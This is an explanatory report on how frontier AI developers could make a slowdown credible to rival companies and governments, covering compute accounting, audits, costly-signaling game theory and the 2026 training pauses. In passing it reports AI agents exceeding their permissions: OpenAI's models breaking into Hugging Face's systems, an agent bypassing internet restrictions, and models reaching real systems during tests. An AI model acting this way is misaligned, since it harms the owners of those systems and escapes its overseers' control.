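# Voluntary transparency measures that make one AI developer's restraint credible to rivals

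## What a rival would need to know about a developer that slows down

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States, while Chinese developers such as Moonshot follow some months behind. Each developer's pace depends partly on how fast it believes the others are moving. If one slows down and nobody else can tell, the others have no new reason to slow down too. The developer then loses part of its lead, and its only benefit is the extra time for its own work.

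Voluntary transparency measures are steps a developer takes, without being legally required to, so that others can check whether it is slowing down. Here, *restraint* means a developer's choice to build more capable AI more slowly than it could. A *rival* is a competing AI company or a foreign government whose own pace depends on what it believes about the developer. A *declaration* is the developer's own statement about its chips, training runs or use of computing power.

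### How developers build a frontier model, and why every stage needs chips

The developer starts with pretraining, feeding trillions of words of text to a neural network, which is in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and software slightly adjusts the weights after each error. A large run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

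Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks in simulated settings called environments, an automatic scorer grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. For both stages, researchers also run many smaller experiments to find out which data, designs and training recipes are worth using in a large training run. Capabilities R&D is all the research, experiments and training that make models more capable.

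After training a model, the developer runs it, which is called inference. Some inference serves customers, and the rest happens inside the company, where the model increasingly helps to build its successor.

These stages all come down to the same arithmetic, mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers, and to a large extent the same chips can do any of it. The chips sit in data centers, buildings with the power and cooling to run them. A cluster is a group of chips with network links fast enough for them to work on one job together. The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (a single addition or multiplication, say), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 of these a second, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to compare fleets. A training run might get 40%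 of that peak in practice, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents working for 90 days delivers roughly

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose the owner of this imaginary cluster postpones a pretraining run by six weeks. That frees about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the owner will probably not leave the chips idle. Developers must book much of their capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use, as The Indian Express explains in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The freed chips might serve customers, run safety research, or run hundreds of small experiments that improve the postponed run. A rival who learns only that the big run has not begun cannot tell which of these happened, and so cannot tell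 how much the developer has slowed down.

### Forms of restraint, and the claim behind each

A developer can promise not to start any training run above a given size. To check this, a rival would need to know the training compute of every large run, wherever it took place. It would also need some assurance that the developer had not split one large run into two smaller ones, with the second starting from the first's final weights.

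A postponed training run is hard to verify because the claim concerns the developer's plans as well as its chips. An outsider who confirms that no run took place in December, for example, still has to establish that one would have taken place if the developer hadn't chosen to delay it. A run can also slip because hardware arrives late. Anthropic has told investors that the chipmaker TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft as cloud partnerships drive revenue, costs*.

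A developer could also spend a smaller share of its compute on capabilities R&D. A rival would then need to know what all the chips were doing and whether the developer had labelled that work honestly. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests requiring companies to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to outside customers. It also points out that an outside firm could buy access, generate training data with the model, and send the data back to the developer, all of which would be recorded as serving a customer. The strictest version, with 100% of compute going to customers, amounts to a full pause on training, though a company could still stockpile data beforehand and its engineers could go on making inference more efficient.

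A developer can also release a new model but wait before using it in its own research. AI Futures Project suggests a rule that only models at least nine months old may assist AI R&D. Anthropic has adopted a much shorter embargo. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though alignment, security and safety work is exempt. The evidence of compliance would be logs of which jobs called which model, and for what purpose. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary by a software engineer, criticizes Anthropic for not naming anyone to check compliance and not promising to publish a log. The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic alone currently decides what counts as safety work, which is hard to distinguish from capabilities work even with the logs.

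Last, a developer can hold back a release. Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but only the developer knows when it was ready. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted by Tech Trenches. But a developer can still use a model to write code before customers can buy it. To judge the pace of development rather than sales, a rival would have to check what the company did with the model in the meantime.

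### What a company asks and what a government asks

A competing company mostly wants to know when the next model will arrive and how good it will be, because revenue can depend heavily on recent releases. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

Some competitors are unusually well placed to find out whether a developer has slowed down, because they supply its computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic while selling AI of their own, and Anthropic describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok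 models. These suppliers each know how many of their own chips Anthropic rents, but they can't determine from that number what the chips compute, and they can't see into each other's data centers. A competitor that rents nothing to Anthropic has to rely on public documents, product tests and industry gossip.

A foreign government needs to know what the whole country is doing. If one American company stops training and three others carry on, Beijing has little reason to relax. It would also want to know whether Washington was using unreleased models for hacking or intelligence work during the pause. It cares less about release dates than about what exists inside the laboratory. A government has satellites and spies that a company lacks, but they may not help much. Anthropic conceded in a June 2026 post, quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential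 IPO*, that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

The same delay also matters differently to a domestic rival and to China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei, announcing a six-week postponement in November, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over a domestic competitor, but only between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. The delay may also directly affect a government whose companies learn by copying. AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress leaves Chinese developers with weaker models to steal or to distill, which means training their own models on another model's outputs.

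### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It doesn't call for slowing down now, which probably explains why so many people signed it. An early tally found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google (1.9%).

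The slowdowns that followed took place without such tools. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused deployment-focused RL training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The public had only OpenAI's word for both dates. "Deployment-focused" is OpenAI's category, so a rival would have needed to see which jobs fell outside it. Monitoring electricity use might not have revealed a pause, since OpenAI could have moved the same chips to other work.

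Anthropic's pause of some RL environments is a slightly better case. The company announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations after its models reached real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's outside testing partners could at least notice that the evaluations had stopped. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, was best placed to observe the pause in the environments because it spent 12 August to 29 October inside the company, according to Tech Trenches. But its main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A rival reading both reports would conclude that a developer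 can pause part of its training and still be accelerating overall.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: outside evaluators with lasting access inside each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that, as ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. The other two steps bind nobody until others join. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, likewise concludes that the company will accept evaluators even if no other company does, but regards the rest of pacing as pointless unless the whole industry takes part. A rival should therefore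 not read the essay as a report that Anthropic had slowed down.

OpenAI announced another pause later that month. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that the company said it would pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they use tools, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September. Customers would have noticed the halt to inference only where it affected products on sale, and they would not have noticed a pause in training or internal testing. OpenAI gave no end date, saying only that it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards.

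The next disclosure came in Anthropic's prospectus, public from 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* first reports that the company paused training of its next flagship model for more than a month. It then describes a risk factor in which Anthropic disclosed only that it had delayed the *start* of pretraining to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. The difference matters to anyone checking, because a halted run leaves a break in a cluster's records, while a run that never began leaves no trace.

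In an essay on 30 November, which Anthropic pitched as a "Part Two" to September's, Amodei said that pretraining had been delayed "by at least six weeks, from November to January", and would be delayed again if safety progress fell short (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to work such as alignment. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day the run begins. METR's stay had ended before November. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a decent reason to believe Anthropic, but it falls short of a check. It supports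 a delay of "more than a month" but doesn't show what the chips were used for instead. Anthropic released two further models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check whether a declaration is *correct*, meaning that what it states is true, and *complete*, meaning that it leaves out nothing relevant. Both standards also apply to declarations about AI.

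Suppose a developer owns one data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It declares that during December 70,000 of them served customers, 30,000 ran safety research, and none did pretraining. An auditor visits, checks the records, and finds every figure accurate. But the developer has also leased 50,000 chips in another country through a subsidiary, and has been pretraining its next model on them since December 1. The declaration is correct but incomplete, and a rival who relied on it would badly misjudge the developer's pace. The auditor could test correctness by visiting the data center and comparing numbers, but to test completeness she would have had to look for a lease that nobody had mentioned to her.

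## When a voluntary disclosure is evidence of restraint

Suppose that developer publishes its December figures before any auditor has visited. How far a rival should change its mind depends on how likely the developer would have been to publish the same figures while racing, that is, while building more capable models as fast as it could. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

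belief after publication = (prior belief in restraint × chance that a restrained developer publishes) ÷ (overall chance of publication)

Say the rival starts by giving 30% to restraint and 70% to racing. A restrained developer would publish the figures with probability 0.9. A racing one could publish the same figures with probability 0.6, perhaps by leaving out a leased cluster. Then the rival's belief in restraint rises to

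(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%.

Now add an audit that cuts the 0.6 to 0.1. The belief rises to

0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79%.

The restrained developer behaves the same way in both cases, but the rival believes it more in the second because a racing developer would probably have failed the audit. For the rival to be 90% confident of restraint, the audit would have to lower the probability that a racing developer could make the same disclosure from 0.6 to about 0.04. An audit that checks only whether the reported information is correct will hardly lower that probability if a racing developer would cheat by leaving chips out. A second audit that also misses omitted chips would add little.

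A rival's confidence after an audit also depends on its confidence beforehand. A foreign government that thought restraint only 5% likely would raise that to about 32% after the same audit. It might also doubt that an American auditor would report an American company's cheating.

### Costs that a racing developer would not pay

An audit works because it prevents a racing developer from publishing the figures that a restrained one could. A disclosure can also be evidence if a racing developer could make it but would lose too much by doing so. A bare announcement of a slowdown meets neither condition. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because a developer loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false. A racing developer that hopes others will relax has at least as much reason to make the announcement as a restrained one, so the rival should keep its estimate at about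 30%.

Statements alone can sometimes be informative. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes how Germany conveyed its position to Russia through private, noncommittal diplomatic statements, which most theories imply should have been impossible. But for a developer's statement to be evidence of restraint, a rival would need a specific reason to think that a racing developer would have said something different.

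The theory of costly signals mostly grew out of military crises, where a government wants to show that it will fight. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of signal. A leader *sinks costs* by spending something now that he won't get back, for example by mobilizing troops. He *ties his hands* by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, for example by making a promise to voters who will punish him for breaking it. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) treats this as the difference between signaling and commitment. Sinking costs shows what the leader already wants, while tying hands changes what he will want to do later.

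In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands. Real signals are often a mixture of the two. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilization costs money and also improves the chance of winning, and bluffing is possible in his model. A delayed training run may be a similar mixture. The developer loses sales, but if it spends the six weeks on experiments, it also gets a better run in January, so it loses less from the delay than a rival might suppose.

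In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds two more kinds of costly signal by asking separately when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Sales lost by delaying a model |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Penalties for a false statement to investors |
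| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Years of accounting for the use of its chips |
| Reducible | Now, with some or all of it back if it keeps its word | A deposit that it forfeits by starting a postponed run early |

The accounting example comes from a 2023 brief by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while sunk, tied-hands and installment costs did so only when they were high.

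A disclosure's high cost does not show restraint if a racing developer would bear it too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this argument about a larger promise, that the US government would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. An aggressive government gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, so it will match any sunk cost, wait, and attack later.

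The same applies to companies. Suppose rivals will slow down if they believe a developer is restrained, and that this is worth $2 billion to a developer that is restrained and $5 billion to one that keeps training in secret and takes the lead. Both would spend $1 billion to be believed. Only the secret racer would spend $3 billion, so spending that much is evidence against restraint.

A deposit that the developer loses if it cheats is better evidence of restraint, because a restrained developer expects to get it back. But the deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating, and someone has to be able to detect the cheating. If the chance of detection is one in two, only a deposit of more than $10 billion would deter the racing developer in this example. Verification and penalties therefore work best together, since better detection allows a smaller deposit.

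Patell and Guest see reducible costs as among the more promising signals, but they raise two problems that apply to every kind of signal. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a sum that looks large today may seem trivial to whoever controls powerful AI. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. At a company, that could mean a new chief executive, or new aims after a bad quarter. Even an accurate figure for December is therefore weak evidence of what the board will decide in March.

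A disclosure's credibility also depends on who would punish a false one. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Anthropic's statement to investors about its delayed run has a similar weakness. Regulators could act if it were false, but shareholders who had profited from a secret lead would have little reason to sue.

### Gestures of the right size

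In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) studies the case closest to a developer's, in which a party wants to show that it is harmless. His central result is that reassurance can succeed if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The gesture must be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy party but not a trustworthy one.

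Yoder and Haynes (2020) present a numerical version of the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (here, to hold back) or compete. Each knows its own type but not the other's.

| Payoff to a player | Both hold back | Only it holds back | Only the other holds back | Neither holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
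| Hostile | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

In a single round, a benign player that thinks the other is benign with probability *p* expects 2*p* − (1 − *p*) from holding back and *p* from competing, so it should hold back only if *p* is at least one half. On these payoffs, the player should still compete after the unaudited disclosure, which raised *p* to 39%, but hold back after the audited one, which raised it to 79%.

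Kydd adds an earlier round in which the players can build trust. Let *w* be the importance of the first round relative to the second, and let trust start at 30%. A hostile player that competes at once expects 0.6*w* in the first round and nothing in the second, because it has revealed that it is hostile. If it pretends to be benign, it expects to lose 0.4*w* in the first round and gain 0.6 in the second, so it does better by pretending when *w* is below 0.6. A benign player that holds back expects to lose 0.1*w* and then gain 0.6, against 0.3*w* from competing, so it holds back when *w* is below 1.5. When *w* is between 0.6 and 1.5, only benign players hold back, so holding back fully reveals that a player is benign.

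Kydd shows that such a range exists however low the initial trust, but it can be very narrow. With trust at 10%, the same calculation gives a range from 0.2 to 0.25, and a developer that misjudged the stakes even slightly would miss it. Patell and Guest's power shift problem then looks even worse. If the eventual prize is far larger than everything at stake today, *w* is close to zero for any gesture a developer can now make, and a hostile player can copy them all with little sacrifice. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was probably too small a sacrifice to be evidence of restraint, since a company that planned to race all autumn could have accepted the same delay.

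Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for real money. As the model predicts, costlier gestures were better evidence: benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative gestures when first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Cooperation between benign players was also most common at middling stakes, as predicted, but it was much rarer than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes. If rivals behave like these students, a restrained developer will need stronger evidence than Bayes' rule suggests, especially with a government that distrusts it from the start.

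### What silence reveals

A rival can also learn from a developer that publishes nothing. In the opening example, silence would lower the rival's belief from 30% to about 10%, or to under 5% if the developer could have had the audit and declined it.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that when disclosure is voluntary, observers can come to assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Suppose five developers devote 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of their compute to capabilities R&D, and each wants to look as restrained as possible and can prove its figure at no cost. If all stay silent, rivals assume the average, 30%, so the developers at 10% and 20% publish. The average of the silent ones is now 40%, so the developer at 30% publishes too. That raises the average to 45%, which gives the developer at 40% a reason to publish, and rivals can then work out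 the last figure for themselves. Economists call this process unraveling.

Unraveling fails if publishing harms the developer enough. Suppose publication helps competitors or attackers, and this does the developer as much harm as 8 extra points of suspicion. The developer at 40% would gain only 5 points by publishing, so it keeps quiet, and rivals can't distinguish it from the one at 50%. Unraveling also fails if nobody can verify the figures, because the developer at 50% can claim 10%.

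Silence is also ambiguous when rivals don't know whether a company has the information. The company may never have sorted its computing jobs into capabilities R&D and everything else. That explanation becomes less convincing once a comparable company has published its own figure.

Some developers also don't want to look restrained, or want to look that way only to some audiences. A figure that reassures a competitor may alarm an investor who is paying for fast progress. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argue that saying nothing can be the safest choice when the audience's preferences are uncertain. They also cite evidence that restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings don't display them, while restaurants with somewhat lower ratings do, to distinguish themselves from those rated lower still. So for now, a rival shouldn't assume that every silent developer is racing.

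### Being believed and being followed

Even a rival that is certain of the developer's restraint may not slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximizing firms that each choose how fast to advance, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the main version, each firm sees exactly how capable the other is, so disclosure would add nothing.

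The outcome then depends on the disaster risk from racing, suitably averaged. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a joint slowdown is stable and unconditional racing is not. Between these two thresholds, both a joint slowdown and unconditional racing are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

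Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a risk of 0.9, where α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. A firm with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both avoid the danger. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. A leader that expects its rival to keep racing therefore won't slow down, no matter how well it could prove that it had done so.

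Disclosure matters more in a second version of the model, where a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its internal models. With a constant risk of 0.9 in the formula, joint restraint is worth 0.400 to each firm. Secret racing is worth 0.345 if the other firm notices and responds at once, and approaches 0.417 if the other firm takes very long to notice. A firm therefore gains from cheating only when detection is slow. At intermediate levels of risk, a developer that reveals its internal progress sooner can make mutual restraint stable where it would otherwise collapse. When the risk is low, no amount of transparency can make restraint stable.

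*Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a model in which firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a delay. This model also has an equilibrium in which both firms race forever. A firm that has stopped loses more the longer its rival takes to stop, which is another reason to make a pause visible quickly.

In Fudenberg and Koh's second version, each firm holds back because the other will start racing if it doesn't. A developer that ties its hands by committing to stay slow whatever happens makes its restraint very believable, but it also tells its rivals that they can race without provoking a response. If it wants them to follow, it would do better to commit on the condition that they slow down too.

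A rival's response to disclosure also depends on how serious it thinks the danger is. A rival that considers the risk small will treat proof of a pause as a chance to get ahead, and better proof will make it more confident in that chance. The disclosed figures may also show the rival how far behind it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants could take unsafe actions that moved them forward faster but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. As the title indicates, falling behind led participants to take the unsafe option.

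Theory gives some support to the same worry. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) recounts an earlier race model in which the race was safest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Public knowledge of capabilities was safer than each team knowing only its own, but only when the teams did not much mind another team winning. A developer that wants to prove it has slowed down should therefore reveal no more than it must about how capable its models already are.

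To reciprocate one American company's pause, a foreign government would have to slow its own country's developers. It may also not regard the company as independent of the US government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. CSET suggests that compatible messages from government and company leaders can make AI commitments more credible. If Washington is promising to win the AI race while a company publishes evidence of its pause, Beijing has good reason to go by what Washington does.

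## Publishing the total compute used in training

Training compute is the simplest figure a developer could publish about a model. Rivals would want it if the developer had promised not to train anything above a certain size. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) study how governments could check such a cap on each other's training runs. They chose this cap partly because the size of a pretraining run is sometimes a proxy for the model's risk, but they add that agreements may later have to focus on post-training or inference.

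### Two ways to calculate a total

One way is to count operations. For each token of text, every parameter (another word for a weight) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

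Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed achieved in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data and for each other. In large training runs it is typically 30–50%, according to *Estimation*, a methods page by the research institute Epoch AI.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example, because Meta published nearly all the inputs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters. It has 405 billion of them, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

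6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. The company used up to 16,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and reached a utilization of 38–43%. At 40%, 16,000 of these chips deliver about 6.33 × 10^18 FLOP a second, so the run would have taken

(3.79 × 10^25) ÷ (6.33 × 10^18) ≈ 6.0 million seconds ≈ 69 days.

Sixty-nine days is a believable length for a large run, so the two methods are consistent. But this is weak evidence that the total is true, because every input came from Meta. A developer that wanted to hide half of its training could publish 7.8 trillion tokens and 35 days, and its figures would be just as consistent. Even if the figures for chips and days are accurate, utilization could be anywhere between 30% and 50%, which makes the highest possible total two-thirds larger than the lowest.

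The check is more reliable when its inputs come from different people. Anyone can download Llama 3.1's weights and count the parameters, and a cloud company knows how many chips it rented to a developer and for how long. But nobody outside the developer can easily count the training tokens. If the developer keeps the model's weights private, a rival would depend mostly on what the cloud company was willing to reveal.

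For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, the first formula counts only those active parameters. Trinity Large, an open model, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the model's training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. A rival who didn't know the number of active parameters and used all 400 billion would calculate 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times too much.

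### What developers disclose now

Few developers now publish what Meta did in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual scorecard, graded 13 companies on their flagship models of spring 2025. It covered 100 kinds of disclosure, nine of them about compute. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run, and only they disclosed a total that included experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on compute, while Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI scored one point out of nine. The most common compute disclosure was the name of the company that provided the chips.

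Wan and colleagues point out that the models with the highest outside estimates of training compute come from the developers that disclose least. This limits the use of published totals as evidence of restraint, since those are the developers whose restraint matters.

Disclosure has also declined. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the 2024 index but gave no figure in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The average score on the whole index fell from 58 to 41, but part of the fall may come from harder grading, because 55 of the 100 items were new and some of the others were stricter.

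IBM's example is weak evidence of what a frontier company would be willing to do. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build. In the Epoch AI study *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. A company that spends that much has more reason to hide how it spends the money.

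Developers of small open models are more forthcoming. Many publish parameter and training token counts, which anyone can multiply to estimate training compute, as *UberWeb* does for more than a dozen models. The largest total in that list is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which is less than a twentieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Outside estimates and their error ranges

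If a developer doesn't publish its total training compute, a rival can try to estimate it. Epoch AI does this for many of the 3,500 or so models in its public database. It prefers to count operations, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilization. If the developer has disclosed too little for either method, Epoch AI can use test scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, uses the curve to estimate how much compute would produce the score of the model in question, and combines the estimates from many benchmarks.

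It gives each record one of three labels, which stand for 90% confidence ranges:

| Label | True value probably lies within | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times, either way | The developer reported the total, or all the inputs |
| Likely | 10 times, either way | An important input is ambiguous, such as the number format the chips used |
| Speculative | About 31 times, either way | Plausible ranges for run length and hardware, often from secondhand reports |

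Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as one example of a model whose training compute estimate is "speculative". If a new model had a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. Outsiders would be about as uncertain about a closed 2026 model, unless its developer disclosed more than OpenAI did about GPT-4.

These ranges are too wide to reveal most kinds of restraint. A developer that used half the compute available to it would have made a real sacrifice, but even a "confident" estimate couldn't distinguish it from one that used all of it. Outside estimates are more useful for catching grossly inaccurate declarations. Competitors would notice if a company published 10^24 FLOP for a model that independent evidence placed near 10^26.

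The benchmark method infers compute from capability, so Epoch AI's curve would overestimate the compute of a developer that used less of it but had better methods. Epoch AI therefore suggests fitting the curve only to models of similar algorithmic efficiency, but outsiders have to guess the efficiency of a closed model. If the developer doesn't release its best model, outsiders have no benchmark scores from which to estimate its compute.

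### What a true total leaves out

Even if the published total is true, the rival has to know what the developer counted. Epoch AI itself uses more than one convention. Its database keeps fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in a separate column, whereas Denain and Wu count post-training as part of a model's final run. The following figures, for an imaginary model, show how much the choice can matter.

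| Work on the model | Compute (10^26 FLOP) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| This year's pretraining, which continued from last year's weights | 1 | 1 |
| Last year's pretraining | 2 | 3 |
| RL and other post-training | 1 | 4 |
| Running an older model to write training data | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 5.5 | 10 |

A developer could honestly publish any of the five totals if it stated its definition. A racing developer would presumably choose the first, and could then publish a total under a cap of 2 × 10^26 while using five times that much compute. A cap therefore needs a definition, shared by all the companies, that counts training from old weights as a continuation of the old run.

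RL is the hardest of these rows to calculate from outside. Much of the work is the model generating attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, and the chips run well below their usual utilization. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilization in their article's main text and 1–10% in its appendix. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips did RL and for how long could still get totals that differed by a factor of 20.

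When a model is trained with synthetic data or distillation from another model, its compute total can leave out the compute used to train that other model. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models during their post-training. The 8-billion-parameter version took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain, roughly one fifty-third as much as the 405B model, but part of its quality comes from the larger model. A rival who saw only the smaller total would underestimate the compute Meta used to produce the 8-billion-parameter model. The other model can also belong to a different developer. Anthropic has said that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign, as Denain and Wu note. Any total that MiniMax published would leave out the compute that Anthropic used to train Claude.

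Experiments are probably the largest omission. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on R&D compute went to the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, it was 12.3% and 22.6%. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it drops to about 12% without that model family. These are shares of spending, and final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP because they use chips more fully than experiments do. If utilization were twice as high in final runs, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be about 17.5% of the FLOP, which would still leave more than four-fifths of its R&D compute outside the totals for its released models.

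A developer could halve the compute used in its final training runs, publish much smaller totals, and give the freed chips to its researchers. A competitor that took the smaller totals as a sign of restraint could be badly wrong.

If a developer publishes compute totals only when it releases models, the totals leave out its unreleased models. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for months in 2026, and totals published at release would not have revealed it until June. Developers also train some models that they never release. A company could fix this by publishing a total for every training run above some size, whether or not it releases the model, but its rivals would then have to trust that the list was complete.

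### Why equal totals don't mean equal capability

A developer can also keep its total compute constant and still build better models, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each FLOP. Some of these gains come from routine changes, such as the new tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) that Meta adopted for Llama 3. It raised the average length of an English token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so the model could read about 24% more English text with the same compute.

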